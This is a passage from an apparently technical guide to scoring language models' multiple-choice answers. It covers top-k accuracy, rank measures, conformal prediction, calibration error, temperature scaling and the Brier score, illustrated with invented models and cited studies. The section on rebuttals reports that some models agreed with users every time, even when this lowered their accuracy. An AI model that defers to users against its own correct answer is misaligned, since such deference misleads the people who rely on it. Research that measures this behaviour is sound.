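It is also uncertain whether Mirror's second choices are better than guessing. The paper doesn't give the number of options per question. With four options, random second choices would get 6 or more of 15 right about 38% of the time, and with five, about 15% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for Mirror's rate runs from about 20% to 64%. The protocol also required the general models to give a single best answer, and the paper doesn't explain how it obtained their second choices.

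### A top-k curve on questions with more options

Second and third choices can be more informative when a question has more options. In *Second Opinion Matters*, Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues (2025) used 500 questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical benchmark that they describe as having 8 to 12 options per question. They tested a system built by Sully AI, where all the authors work. The system passes each question to several language models, each playing a different medical specialist, and combines the probabilities they give.

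Sully's system had a top-1 accuracy of 61.2% and a top-3 accuracy of 89%. The corresponding figures were 53.0% and 74% for OpenAI's o3, and 44.1% and 66% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper shows top-2 accuracy only in a chart, but the same calculation works for second and third choices together. The correct option was ranked second or third in about 72% of Sully's errors, 45% of o3's and 39% of Gemini's. The rate expected by chance is 2/(K − 1), which is 29% with 8 options and 18% with 12. All three systems therefore seem to have had partial knowledge on many of the questions they got wrong.

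Unlike Mirror, Sully's system still leads after its advantage at first choice is removed. But its ranking came from full probability distributions, while the other models returned ranked lists or confidence scores in a single reply. Sully's method also raises the score of options that several specialists rank highly, counting a second place half as much as a first and a third place a quarter as much. When the specialists disagree, one specialist's first choice can become the system's second. The high top-3 accuracy may therefore come partly from asking several models, and a fairer comparison would give o3 and Gemini several attempts too.

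These figures only loosely constrain the mean rank. Sully's top-4 accuracy was over 90%, so the formula puts its mean rank between 1.6 and 2.7 if every question has at most 12 options. For o3, without a figure beyond top-3, the range is 2.0 to 4.3. This range is wide because each question where the correct option ranks fourth or lower can add anything from 4 to 12 to the sum of ranks. A few very bad rankings can therefore change the mean rank considerably without affecting top-3 accuracy.

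### Second answers after a rebuttal

An evaluator without access to probabilities might try to get a second choice by telling the model that its first answer was wrong. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) studied a related situation in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*. They tested OpenAI models on two physics questions in 17 settings, which differed in the model or in how much it reasoned.

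They first asked each question 40 times in each setting. They then started new conversations with an invented history in which the model had given one answer and the user had objected and argued for another. They did this ten times for every pair of answers and recorded which option the model chose next.

The first question is how fast a basketball is moving at the bottom of a ramp one metre high. The best of the three answers is 3.4 m/s, the speed of a rolling hollow sphere. A rolling solid sphere would reach 3.7 m/s, and the third answer, 4.4 m/s, ignores rolling. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-mini answered 4.4 m/s in all 40 first attempts. In the later conversations, it chose 3.4 m/s whenever either side had mentioned it, which was 67% of the time. Otherwise it chose 3.7 m/s, the better of the two answers discussed.

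GPT-5-mini could evidently recognise the best answer without being able to produce it. Ranks based on repeated samples would not have shown this, because the best and second-best answers would have tied at zero votes. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning showed a milder form of the same pattern. It gave the best answer once in 40 first attempts, less often than either alternative, but chose it in 72% of the later conversations.

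The second question has five options and asks which path in a picture a ball follows after its string breaks. GPT-4.1-mini never got this right at first, but chose the correct option in 20% of the later conversations. It agreed with the user every time, and the user argued for the correct option in a fifth of the conversations, so the 20% is not evidence of partial knowledge. For GPT-5-nano with high reasoning, the same deference lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 20%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning instead mostly defended the answer it had supposedly given, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 22.5%.

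The first and second figures here are not top-1 and top-2 accuracy, so they should not be used to compute second-choice accuracy. The researchers wrote the answer that the user objected to, regardless of what the model itself would have answered, and the model could repeat that answer. Its next answer therefore depended on its knowledge of physics, its tendency to agree, and which answers the conversation had mentioned. Asking for a first and a second choice in the same reply removes the objection and so avoids much of this problem.

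*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) links recognition to rank more directly. When a model wrote its own answer and got it wrong, the paper counts the error as a near miss if the model then picked the right answer from a list in at least three of four option orders. Near misses made up 60% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B, 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

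For each error, the study also ranked the candidate answers by the probability the model gave to their first token. These ranks carried information about which errors were near misses, but the model's confidence in its written reply did not. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model nearly had the answer should therefore use the correct option's rank rather than the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

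### What an ordering leaves out

Models N and C differ only in sharpness, so they score identically on every measure in this section. They are equally useful to someone who reads both options before deciding, but C is much more dangerous for someone who acts on the first choice whenever the model is confident.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found a similar difference between ranking and probability in three commercial decision models (Jev, d1 and GPT-6 Luna). When a list contained several correct choices, the models put most of the probability on one of them, even when they ranked every correct choice above every distractor. Identical copies of a correct choice also got different probabilities, depending partly on their position. If a question has a second defensible answer that its writer overlooked, a rank of 2 for the official answer may only mean that the model ranked the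 other one first.

Near-ties are a problem for model S, as they are when options are scored in isolation. Model S gives its three lowest-ranked options 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, so a tiny change could move the correct option from second place to fourth. A rank of 2 is better evidence of partial knowledge when the second option is well ahead of the third, as with model N's 0.40 and 0.05. Evaluators who have the probabilities can check for near-ties by counting how often the second and third options are within, say, 0.02 of each other.

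Mean rank also does not show how the ranks are distributed. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and both have a mean rank of 2. One always ranks the correct option second, above two distractors. The other ranks it first on two thirds of the questions and last, below all three distractors, on the rest. Their top-1 accuracies are 0% and 67%, and their second-choice accuracies on errors are 100% and 0%. Reporting top-k accuracy at every k removes this ambiguity and takes only K − 1 numbers.

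### Reciprocal rank

Search engine researchers often use the reciprocal of the rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of these values over all questions, and higher is better. When a list contains several correct results, only the first counts.

*Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to combine several answers from one model. The model ranks the options in each answer, and the option with the highest mean reciprocal rank becomes the final answer. In the paper's example, the model produces the orders a, c, b and b, a, c. Option a scores (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, b scores about 0.67 and c about 0.42, so a is chosen.

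As a measure of partial knowledge, reciprocal rank puts a lot of weight on first place. Moving the correct option from second to first adds 0.5, while moving it from fourth to third adds only 0.08. Mean rank treats both moves as equal. Written in terms of top-k accuracy for four options, the formula is:

mean reciprocal rank = 1/4 + A(1)/2 + A(2)/6 + A(3)/12

Reciprocal rank gives top-1 accuracy three times as much weight as top-2 and six times as much as top-3. N and C score 0.70 and S scores 0.62, compared with 0.52 for random orderings. Of the two models with a mean rank of 2, the one that always ranks the correct option second scores 0.50 and the other scores 0.75. The first score is below chance, although that model reliably rules out half the options. Reciprocal rank suits uses where a person mostly looks at the first result, but mean rank or second-choice accuracy is better for detecting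 partial knowledge.

### Prediction sets of varying size

Top-k accuracy uses the same k for every question, even though a model may put most of its probability on one option in one question and spread it over three in the next. Conformal prediction lets the number of options vary by question. *Monty Hall and Optimized Conformal Prediction to Improve Decision-Making with LLMs* (Vishwakarma, Mishler et al., 2025) describes how it works for multiple-choice questions.

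The evaluator first chooses how often the prediction set should contain the correct option, such as 95% of the time. Using calibration questions with known answers, the evaluator then finds a threshold that the model's score for the correct option reaches on about 95% of the questions. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option whose score is at least as high as the threshold. A large prediction set indicates that the model is uncertain.

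Suppose half the questions on a test are easy for a model, which gives the correct option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. On the other half, it behaves like model N. The lowest score of any correct option is 0.40, so the evaluator uses that as the threshold. The set then contains one option on the easy questions and two on the hard ones, or 1.5 on average. A fixed top-2 list would include the correct option just as often but would always contain two options.

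When the target is fixed, average set size can be used to compare models in the same way as mean rank. With random scores, the sets would have to average 3.8 options to include the correct one of four 95% of the time. If each model were tested only on its own kind of question, the sets would contain two options for model N and all four for model S. They would also contain two for model C, because the calibration questions would lower its threshold to 0.03. The method therefore compensates for C's overconfidence, but this also means that the overconfidence can't be detected from the set sizes.

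The 95% holds on average over questions, provided that the new ones come from the same source as the calibration questions. It isn't guaranteed for each subject or set size. A model might reach 99% on easy questions and 85% on hard ones, so someone who looks only at the sets with three options can't count on 95%. The guarantee holds for any scores, even random ones, so reaching the target is evidence of knowledge only if the sets are also small.

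Vishwakarma and colleagues also used the sets to ask questions again. If a set contained more than one option but not all of them, they removed the other options, relabelled the rest from A onwards and gave the model the shorter question. They tested this with Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Phi-3 models on exam questions, questions about common misconceptions and the choice of software tools, and found that it improved accuracy. A high target leaves most of the distractors in the question, while a low one more often removes the correct option, so the model can no longer answer correctly.

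Removing options does not by itself change the order of those that remain. If the evaluator removes N's two weakest options and rescales the probabilities of the other two, 0.50 and 0.40 become 0.56 and 0.44, and N still chooses the distractor. Any improvement must come from the model responding differently to the shorter list.

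## Expected calibration error and overconfident mistakes

Models N and C have the same top-k accuracy and mean rank. Both are right on 40% of the questions, but N's confidence, the probability it gives to its first choice, is 0.50 and C's is 0.97. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Brom and Weigang (2026) stress in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of answers. One wrong answer at 0.8 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets a fifth of such answers wrong.

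### Calculating the error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so the evaluator groups similar ones:

1. For every question, record the model's confidence and whether its first choice was correct.
2. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen bins of equal width.
3. In each bin, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.
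4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

If bin b holds n_b of the n answers, the formula is:

ECE = the sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidences fall into three bins.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
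| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.08. The calculation is simpler for the three invented models, because each uses the same confidence for all its answers and fills only one bin. N's ECE is |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.10, and C's is |0.40 − 0.97| = 0.57. S has the best ECE, |0.40 − 0.40| = 0, even though its second choices are no better than guesses.

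Published figures often come from variants of this calculation. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the differences before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large differences count for more. The RMS error in the example with 100 questions is 0.092. Scale AI reports an RMS error alongside accuracy for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions.

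Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the answers by confidence and keep two running totals, one of the confidences and one of the correct answers, both divided by the number of questions. Their measure is the largest difference between the two totals. If a model is overconfident at every level, the difference grows until the last answer, where it equals the calibration error.

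ECE also depends on which number the evaluator treats as confidence. Laya, an open decision model, returns both the probability of its answer and a field named "confidence", which for most question types measures how concentrated the whole distribution is. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two on the same 1,040 answers and found an ECE of 0.072 for the probability and 0.307 for the "confidence" field.

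### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Mean confidence minus overall accuracy does show this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the calibration gap, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. The gap is +0.10 for N, +0.57 for C and 0 for S.

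In the example with 100 questions, the gap is +0.07, slightly less than the ECE of 0.08, because the model is underconfident in its lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal only when no bins err in opposite directions.

This lets readers infer the direction of the error from a few published figures. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometry and to estimate its chances of success. Its mean estimate was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. The gap of 0.514 is practically the same as the reported ECE of 0.513, so the model must have been overconfident at almost every level of confidence.

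Mean confidence on wrong answers is 0.50 for N, 0.97 for C and 0.40 for S. Of the three, only C makes mistakes with confidence above 0.9.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated 123 answers at 90 or more. Those ratings averaged 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were correct, leaving 21 overconfident mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition.

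### Confidence in the first two choices

Ordinary ECE does not measure the calibration of a model's second choice, which is often the correct option when the model has partial knowledge. Gupta and colleagues define calibration for any number of top choices. For the first two, the evaluator adds their probabilities and compares the sum with top-2 accuracy. The evaluator can also check the second choice on its own.

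| | Model N | Model C | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: probability | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| First choice: share correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second choice: probability | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Second choice: share correct | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| First two: probability | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| First two: share correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

N is overconfident about its first choice but underconfident about its first two together, because it puts 0.10 on the last two options, which are never correct. C is perfectly calibrated on its first two together, because its overconfidence in the first and underconfidence in the second cancel out. A person who can check both of C's options can rely on their total of 1.00. But a person who looked at the separate probabilities would dismiss the second option, which is correct more often than the first.

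A low calibration error is easier to reach when more of a model's top choices are counted. On a four-option question, the probabilities of the top four choices add up to 1 and one of them is always correct, so the error is zero for any model. The same is true of the top two choices on a two-option question.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, apply the idea to open questions, where a model writes several answers and gives a confidence for each. If only one answer can be correct, they add the confidences. If several can be, they treat the answers as independent and calculate the chance that at least one is correct. For confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the first method gives 1.00 and the second gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.71. They argue that training a model to give a single best answer tends to suppress the alternatives. When they trained Qwen3-8B to give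 sets of answers with confidences, the sets were better calibrated than those from models trained on single answers.

### Errors that the bins hide

Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.42, and the other half have a confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.88. With a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. If the evaluator splits the bin at 0.65, the ECE rises to 0.20, even though the model's answers and confidences are the same.

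Narrower bins can't fix this when the two kinds of answers have the same confidence. A model might be 80% confident on every question but right on all the history questions and 60% of the medical ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall ECE is 0, yet it is 0.20 in both subjects. The evaluator has to calculate the error separately for each subject.

Khan and Misri found this problem in Laya. Its overall ECE on 1,065 questions was 0.073, which looks acceptable, but when they grouped the questions by type and number of options, the average calibration error across groups was 0.143. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with many options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. The second group had more questions, which helped to hide the overconfidence in the first. Even within the second group, the gap ranged from −0.22 for Japanese texts to +0.15 for Arabic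 ones. The questions were synthetic and another language model labeled them, so these figures are specific to that test.

The choice of bins mattered less in their data. Across five binning rules, the average group error ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, and the three sets of confidences they compared kept the same order.

An evaluator can also group answers by the class the model predicts. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) found visibly more miscalibration in an image classifier when predictions were grouped this way than when they were all pooled. In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator could check whether a model is more overconfident when it answers A than when it answers D.

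### Error from small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never has an ECE of zero on a real test. If it answers ten questions with a confidence of 0.50, it will often get four or six right. Either result raises the ECE by 0.10, because the ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence. For a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.50 on every question, the average ECE is 0.123 with ten questions, 0.040 with a hundred and 0.013 with a thousand.

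If N's results came from a real test with ten questions, its ECE of 0.10 would therefore not indicate miscalibration. C's ECE would, because a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.97 has an average ECE of only 0.044 on ten questions. Using more bins makes this problem worse because each bin contains fewer answers.

In *Typedbench*, a benchmark for decision models, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the calibration error is due to chance. They keep a model's confidences but replace its results with random ones, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.8 has a 0.8 probability of counting as correct. They do this 200 times and call the average ECE the "null ECE". The ratio of the real ECE to the null ECE averages 1 for a calibrated model, though it can reach about 1.5 by chance.

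Almost every model tested had a higher ECE than the null on almost every question type, often several times higher. In the main calibration test, Jev and the open models built on text generators were underconfident on every question type. Laya was mostly overconfident on the question types it did badly on. Jev was overconfident on one additional task, recognising the intent behind possibly harmful requests. Deußer and colleagues had found Jev well calibrated on a broad collection of public datasets, so the result depends heavily on the questions.

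Khan and Misri used a stricter threshold, the ECE that a calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time. With only 25 yes/no questions, that threshold was 0.195. Laya's confidence was 0.12 below its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.154, which is too low to establish underconfidence by this test.

### Low error without useful confidence

Model S has a perfect ECE because its confidence always equals its average accuracy. But it gives 0.40 to right and wrong answers alike, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which to trust. Gupta and colleagues point out that a classifier can ignore its input and still be calibrated by returning each class's frequency.

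For the same reason, a model can lower its ECE by reporting less informative confidences. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Confidences of 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones would be calibrated, but so would 0.7 on every question. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't reward the more informative confidences, whereas the Brier score does.

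Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If a model's right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. N, C and S all have an AUROC of 0.5, the chance level, because every pair is a tie.

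Good discrimination doesn't imply good calibration either. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but with an accuracy of 40%, the ECE would be 0.59. A user who knew the pattern could identify every mistake, but one who took the confidence levels literally would trust the wrong answers too.

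They also warn against comparing discrimination between models of different ability, because a model that is better at the task has more information for judging its answers. In one experiment, models had to detect whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence. GPT-5 was more than twice as sensitive as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on the task itself. After accounting for this, the researchers found no clear practical difference in how well the three models used the available information to rate their confidence.

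Decision models often discriminate well. Brom and Weigang report AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96 for Jev and versions of Laya. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev ranked its own errors at least as well as any other model on every question type in their main test, even though it was underconfident. But in a control where they removed a fact needed to choose between two priority levels, Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 0.89, although the two were equally good options and should have got about 0.5 each.

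### How training changes confidence

In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues tested language models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt labelled the options with letters and listed them all before the model answered. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the tasks in one large collection. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

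Further training after pretraining tends to make a language model's calibration worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) documented this effect. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama models with versions trained further on human conversations or preferences. On average over seven tasks, every further-trained version had a higher ECE than its original, regardless of model size.

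He et al. separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format, such as whether to begin with a letter or an explanation. The original models often assigned little total probability to the answer letters, so they seemed underconfident until the prompt included examples of the format. Further training changed the format preference and also raised confidence in the answer, though it added little knowledge of the tested subjects. In one Mistral model, confidence stayed the same during training on example replies and rose sharply only during training on preferences between replies.

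Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended the comparison to up to 20 open models and seven datasets. In their first experiment, they measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter on four multiple-choice datasets, ranging from factual recall to expert-level science. Many instruction-tuned models, with Mistral's the main exception, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence because it removes the differences in confidence between questions.

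Model C shows why ECE can miss overconfident mistakes. Its confidence is always 0.97, so its ECE depends only on how difficult the questions are. On the invented test, C gets 40% of the answers right and its ECE is 0.57. On a test where it got 97% right, its ECE would be 0, even though it would still give every wrong answer with a confidence of 0.97.

Models that reason before answering fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early, and their letter probabilities were as extreme as those of instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at length, and their probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated. The groups differed by provider rather than by model size or design, so Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods caused the difference. They could not test this because the providers don't publish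 those methods.

A second experiment, with 685,000 longer replies, compared four ways of measuring confidence. Only the agreement between ten separate replies was well calibrated, while written probabilities and two methods based on token probabilities did poorly. This fits the earlier point that a model's uncertainty may lie in the differences between runs of reasoning rather than in the final letter. Agreement is still a poor measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time.

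### Stated confidence in recent models

Recent tests of commercial models mostly ask them to state their confidence. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions about physical situations, precise calculations, exact words in well-known books and facts a model cannot know. Fifteen models each answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 that their answer was correct. A human volunteer had internet access and one minute per question.

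| Test-taker | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

GPT-5 Low and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost equally accurate, but Opus 4.5 had nearly twice the expected calibration error (ECE). Differences among the best-calibrated models are less meaningful because the test is short. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 100 questions with a confidence of 0.95, 50 with 0.25, 25 with 0.75 and 25 with 0.55 would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, purely by chance.

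Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical situations and exact words. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave 25% as their confidence, as if guessing, but were right considerably more often. One question was about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. A model may not have learned the answer but still have learned which colours are common for kiosks, and its stated confidence would then leave out that partial knowledge.

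ECE values from different tests aren't directly comparable. *MSQA* (2026) asked short factual questions about many cultures, and most of the models it tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%. The paper calls only GPT-5.2, which had an ECE of 0.341, reasonably calibrated. Almost the same ECE was by far the worst result in *ConfidenceBench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in *ConfidenceBench* but had an ECE of 0.391 in *MSQA*.

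### A test with known probabilities

ECE compares probabilities with outcomes, and it takes many outcomes to estimate a frequency. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) introduced Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset of 365 items for which the correct probability is known exactly. Each item describes a situation that determines the probability of an event. Some items state the probability directly, some give counts, and some require Bayes' rule. The evaluator compares the model's probability with the exact value, so even one item provides useful information about how accurate the model's probabilities are.

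Porcedda put every item to Jev as a choice between "True" and "False", as a yes/no question and as a rating on a ten-level scale. Jev's probabilities were off from the correct ones by an average of 0.236 for the choice, 0.082 for the yes/no question and 0.114 for the scale. SemIf, which offers only choices, was off by an average of 0.371. A model that always answered 0.5 would be off by an average of 0.25 if the correct probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Jev's 0.236 for the choice was hardly better.

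All three formats should have produced the same number. In the choice format, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability whenever A was more likely than not. Porcedda suggests that Jev internally has a third answer, "uncertain", whose probability is lost when the other two are rescaled to add up to 1. Correcting for this reduced the average distance from 0.236 to 0.120. Porcedda fitted the correction to Sys1Cal-v1, so it may work less well on other questions. Its success also doesn't prove that Jev works this way.

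The test measures whether a model can turn a description of chances into the right probability. A model could score perfectly and still be overconfident about medicine, because the test doesn't measure whether its confidence matches the reliability of its own knowledge. But the large differences between formats show that an evaluator shouldn't assume Jev's probabilities for listed options mean the same as its yes/no probabilities.

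### Temperature scaling

An evaluator can often improve calibration without retraining the model. Temperature scaling raises every option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new p(A) = p(A)^(1/T) / [p(A)^(1/T) + p(B)^(1/T) + p(C)^(1/T) + p(D)^(1/T)]

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The order of the options on each question stays the same, so top-k accuracy and mean rank don't change. Applying a temperature of 1/15 to N's probabilities gives C's, so applying a temperature of 15 to C's gives N's again. This only works with C's exact probabilities. The rounded values of 0.97, 0.03, 0 and 0 become 0.56, 0.44, 0 and 0, because a zero stays zero at any temperature.

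However, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. N's first choice has a probability of 0.50, and S's has 0.40. At a temperature of 1/3, N's rises to 0.66, but S's rises further, to 0.73, because S has no strong second choice. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC of a model that resembles N on some questions and S on others.

Evaluators choose the temperature using questions with known answers, usually by picking the value that gives the correct options the highest average log-probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback was badly overconfident, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions.

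Temperature scaling can fail with a model like N because no single temperature corrects both the error for its first choice and the error for its first two. A temperature of about 1.94 changes N's probabilities to 0.40, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12, which makes the first choice perfectly calibrated. But the first two choices then total 0.76, although one of them is always correct, so their error grows from 0.10 to 0.24. The usual fitting method instead gives a temperature of about 0.57, which makes the probabilities 0.59, 0.39, 0.01 and 0.01, because taking probability from the last two options improves the fit more than the extra confidence in the first choice worsens it. N's ordinary ECE then rises from 0.10 to 0.19.

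A single temperature also fails when groups of questions need opposite corrections. The best temperature for Laya was 4.20 on questions with many options and 0.75 on those with three to five. When Khan and Misri fitted a single temperature of 2.43 to all the questions, the overall ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173. Fitting a separate temperature to each group lowered it to 0.039, and as few as ten labelled questions per group were enough for most of the improvement. Rounding was again a problem, because most answers to questions with many options included at least one probability of exactly zero, and the best temperature for that group ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on what small number replaced the zeros.

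If confidence no longer varies with how likely an answer is to be right, temperature scaling can't restore the lost information, as Müller and colleagues note. It can lower C's confidence from 0.97 to 0.40 on every question, but C's confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers.

A temperature fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh, repeating this for each set. Calibration improved on five sets and got worse on two. The average group error fell in 31 of 33 versions of Laya when the fitting and test questions came from the same mixture, but in only 21 when the test questions came from a set not used for fitting. Khan and Misri also cite Teke's study of a Turkish decision model, where temperature scaling improved calibration on the development questions but raised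 the error on new customer-support questions from 0.027 to 0.045.

Confidence thresholds have the same weakness. Brom and Weigang used English requests to choose a threshold above which 95% of Jev's answers should be correct, then applied it to the same kind of request in 51 other languages and regional variants. The threshold met the 95% target in only eight of them.

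## The Brier score

Expected calibration error uses only a model's confidence in its first choice, and a model can lower it by reporting less informative confidences. The original Brier score avoids both problems because it compares the probability of every option with whether that option is correct, separately for each question.

### Brier's definition

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Weather forecasters knew how their forecasts would be marked, and some forecast whatever would earn the best mark instead of what they expected. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

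For each possible outcome, take the difference between its probability and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Square these differences, add them up, and average the sums over all forecasts. In a multiple-choice test the outcomes are the options, so the score for one question with K options is:

Brier score = (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²

where p is an option's probability and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for a distractor. A perfect answer scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, for a model that puts all its probability on one distractor. It is off by 1 on that distractor and by 1 again on the correct option.

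Multiplying out the squares gives a form that is easier to use:

Brier score = sum of the squared probabilities − 2 × probability of the correct option + 1

Model N's squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.16, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.415. When N ranks the correct option first, it scores 0.415 − 1.00 + 1 = 0.415. When N ranks it second, it scores 0.415 − 0.80 + 1 = 0.615. N's average over four questions of the first kind and six of the second is 0.535.

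| | Model N | Model C | Model S | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.415 | 0.942 | 0.280 | 0.250 |
| Score if the correct option is first | 0.415 | 0.002 | 0.480 | 0.750 |
| Score if it is second | 0.615 | 1.882 | 0.860 | 0.750 |
| Average over the ten questions | 0.535 | 1.130 | 0.720 | 0.750 |

A uniform guess, with 0.25 on each of four options, scores 0.75 whichever option is correct. N does much better than that and S only slightly better. C does far worse, although it orders the options exactly as N does. Because its probabilities are sharper, C scores 0.41 better than N on each question it gets right and 1.27 worse on each one it gets wrong. If the correct option always came second on its errors, C would have to be right on about 75% of the questions to overtake N.

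Real models can be in C's position. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,816 four-option medical questions in English. It got 56.1% of them right, more than twice the rate of guessing, but its Brier score was 0.806. Its confidence was above 0.99 on 68.9% of the questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Each of these wrong answers has a Brier score of at least 1.96, so they account for more than half of the total score, though they occur on only 24% of the questions. A weaker model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, got only 36.9% right but scored almost the same, 0.815, because its mean confidence was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for Qwen.

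An evaluator who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate the Brier score without bias from two independent samples per question. The estimate is 1, plus 1 if the two answers agree, minus 1 for each correct answer. On average this equals the formula above, because the chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a similar sample-based estimate to evaluate a language model whose likelihoods are unavailable. The estimate for a single question is very noisy, so the method needs a test with many questions.

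### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a model believes that the options are correct with probabilities q₁ to q_K but reports p₁ to p_K. By its own beliefs, it should expect the score:

sum of p² − 2 × sum of pq + 1 = sum of (p − q)² + (1 − sum of q²)

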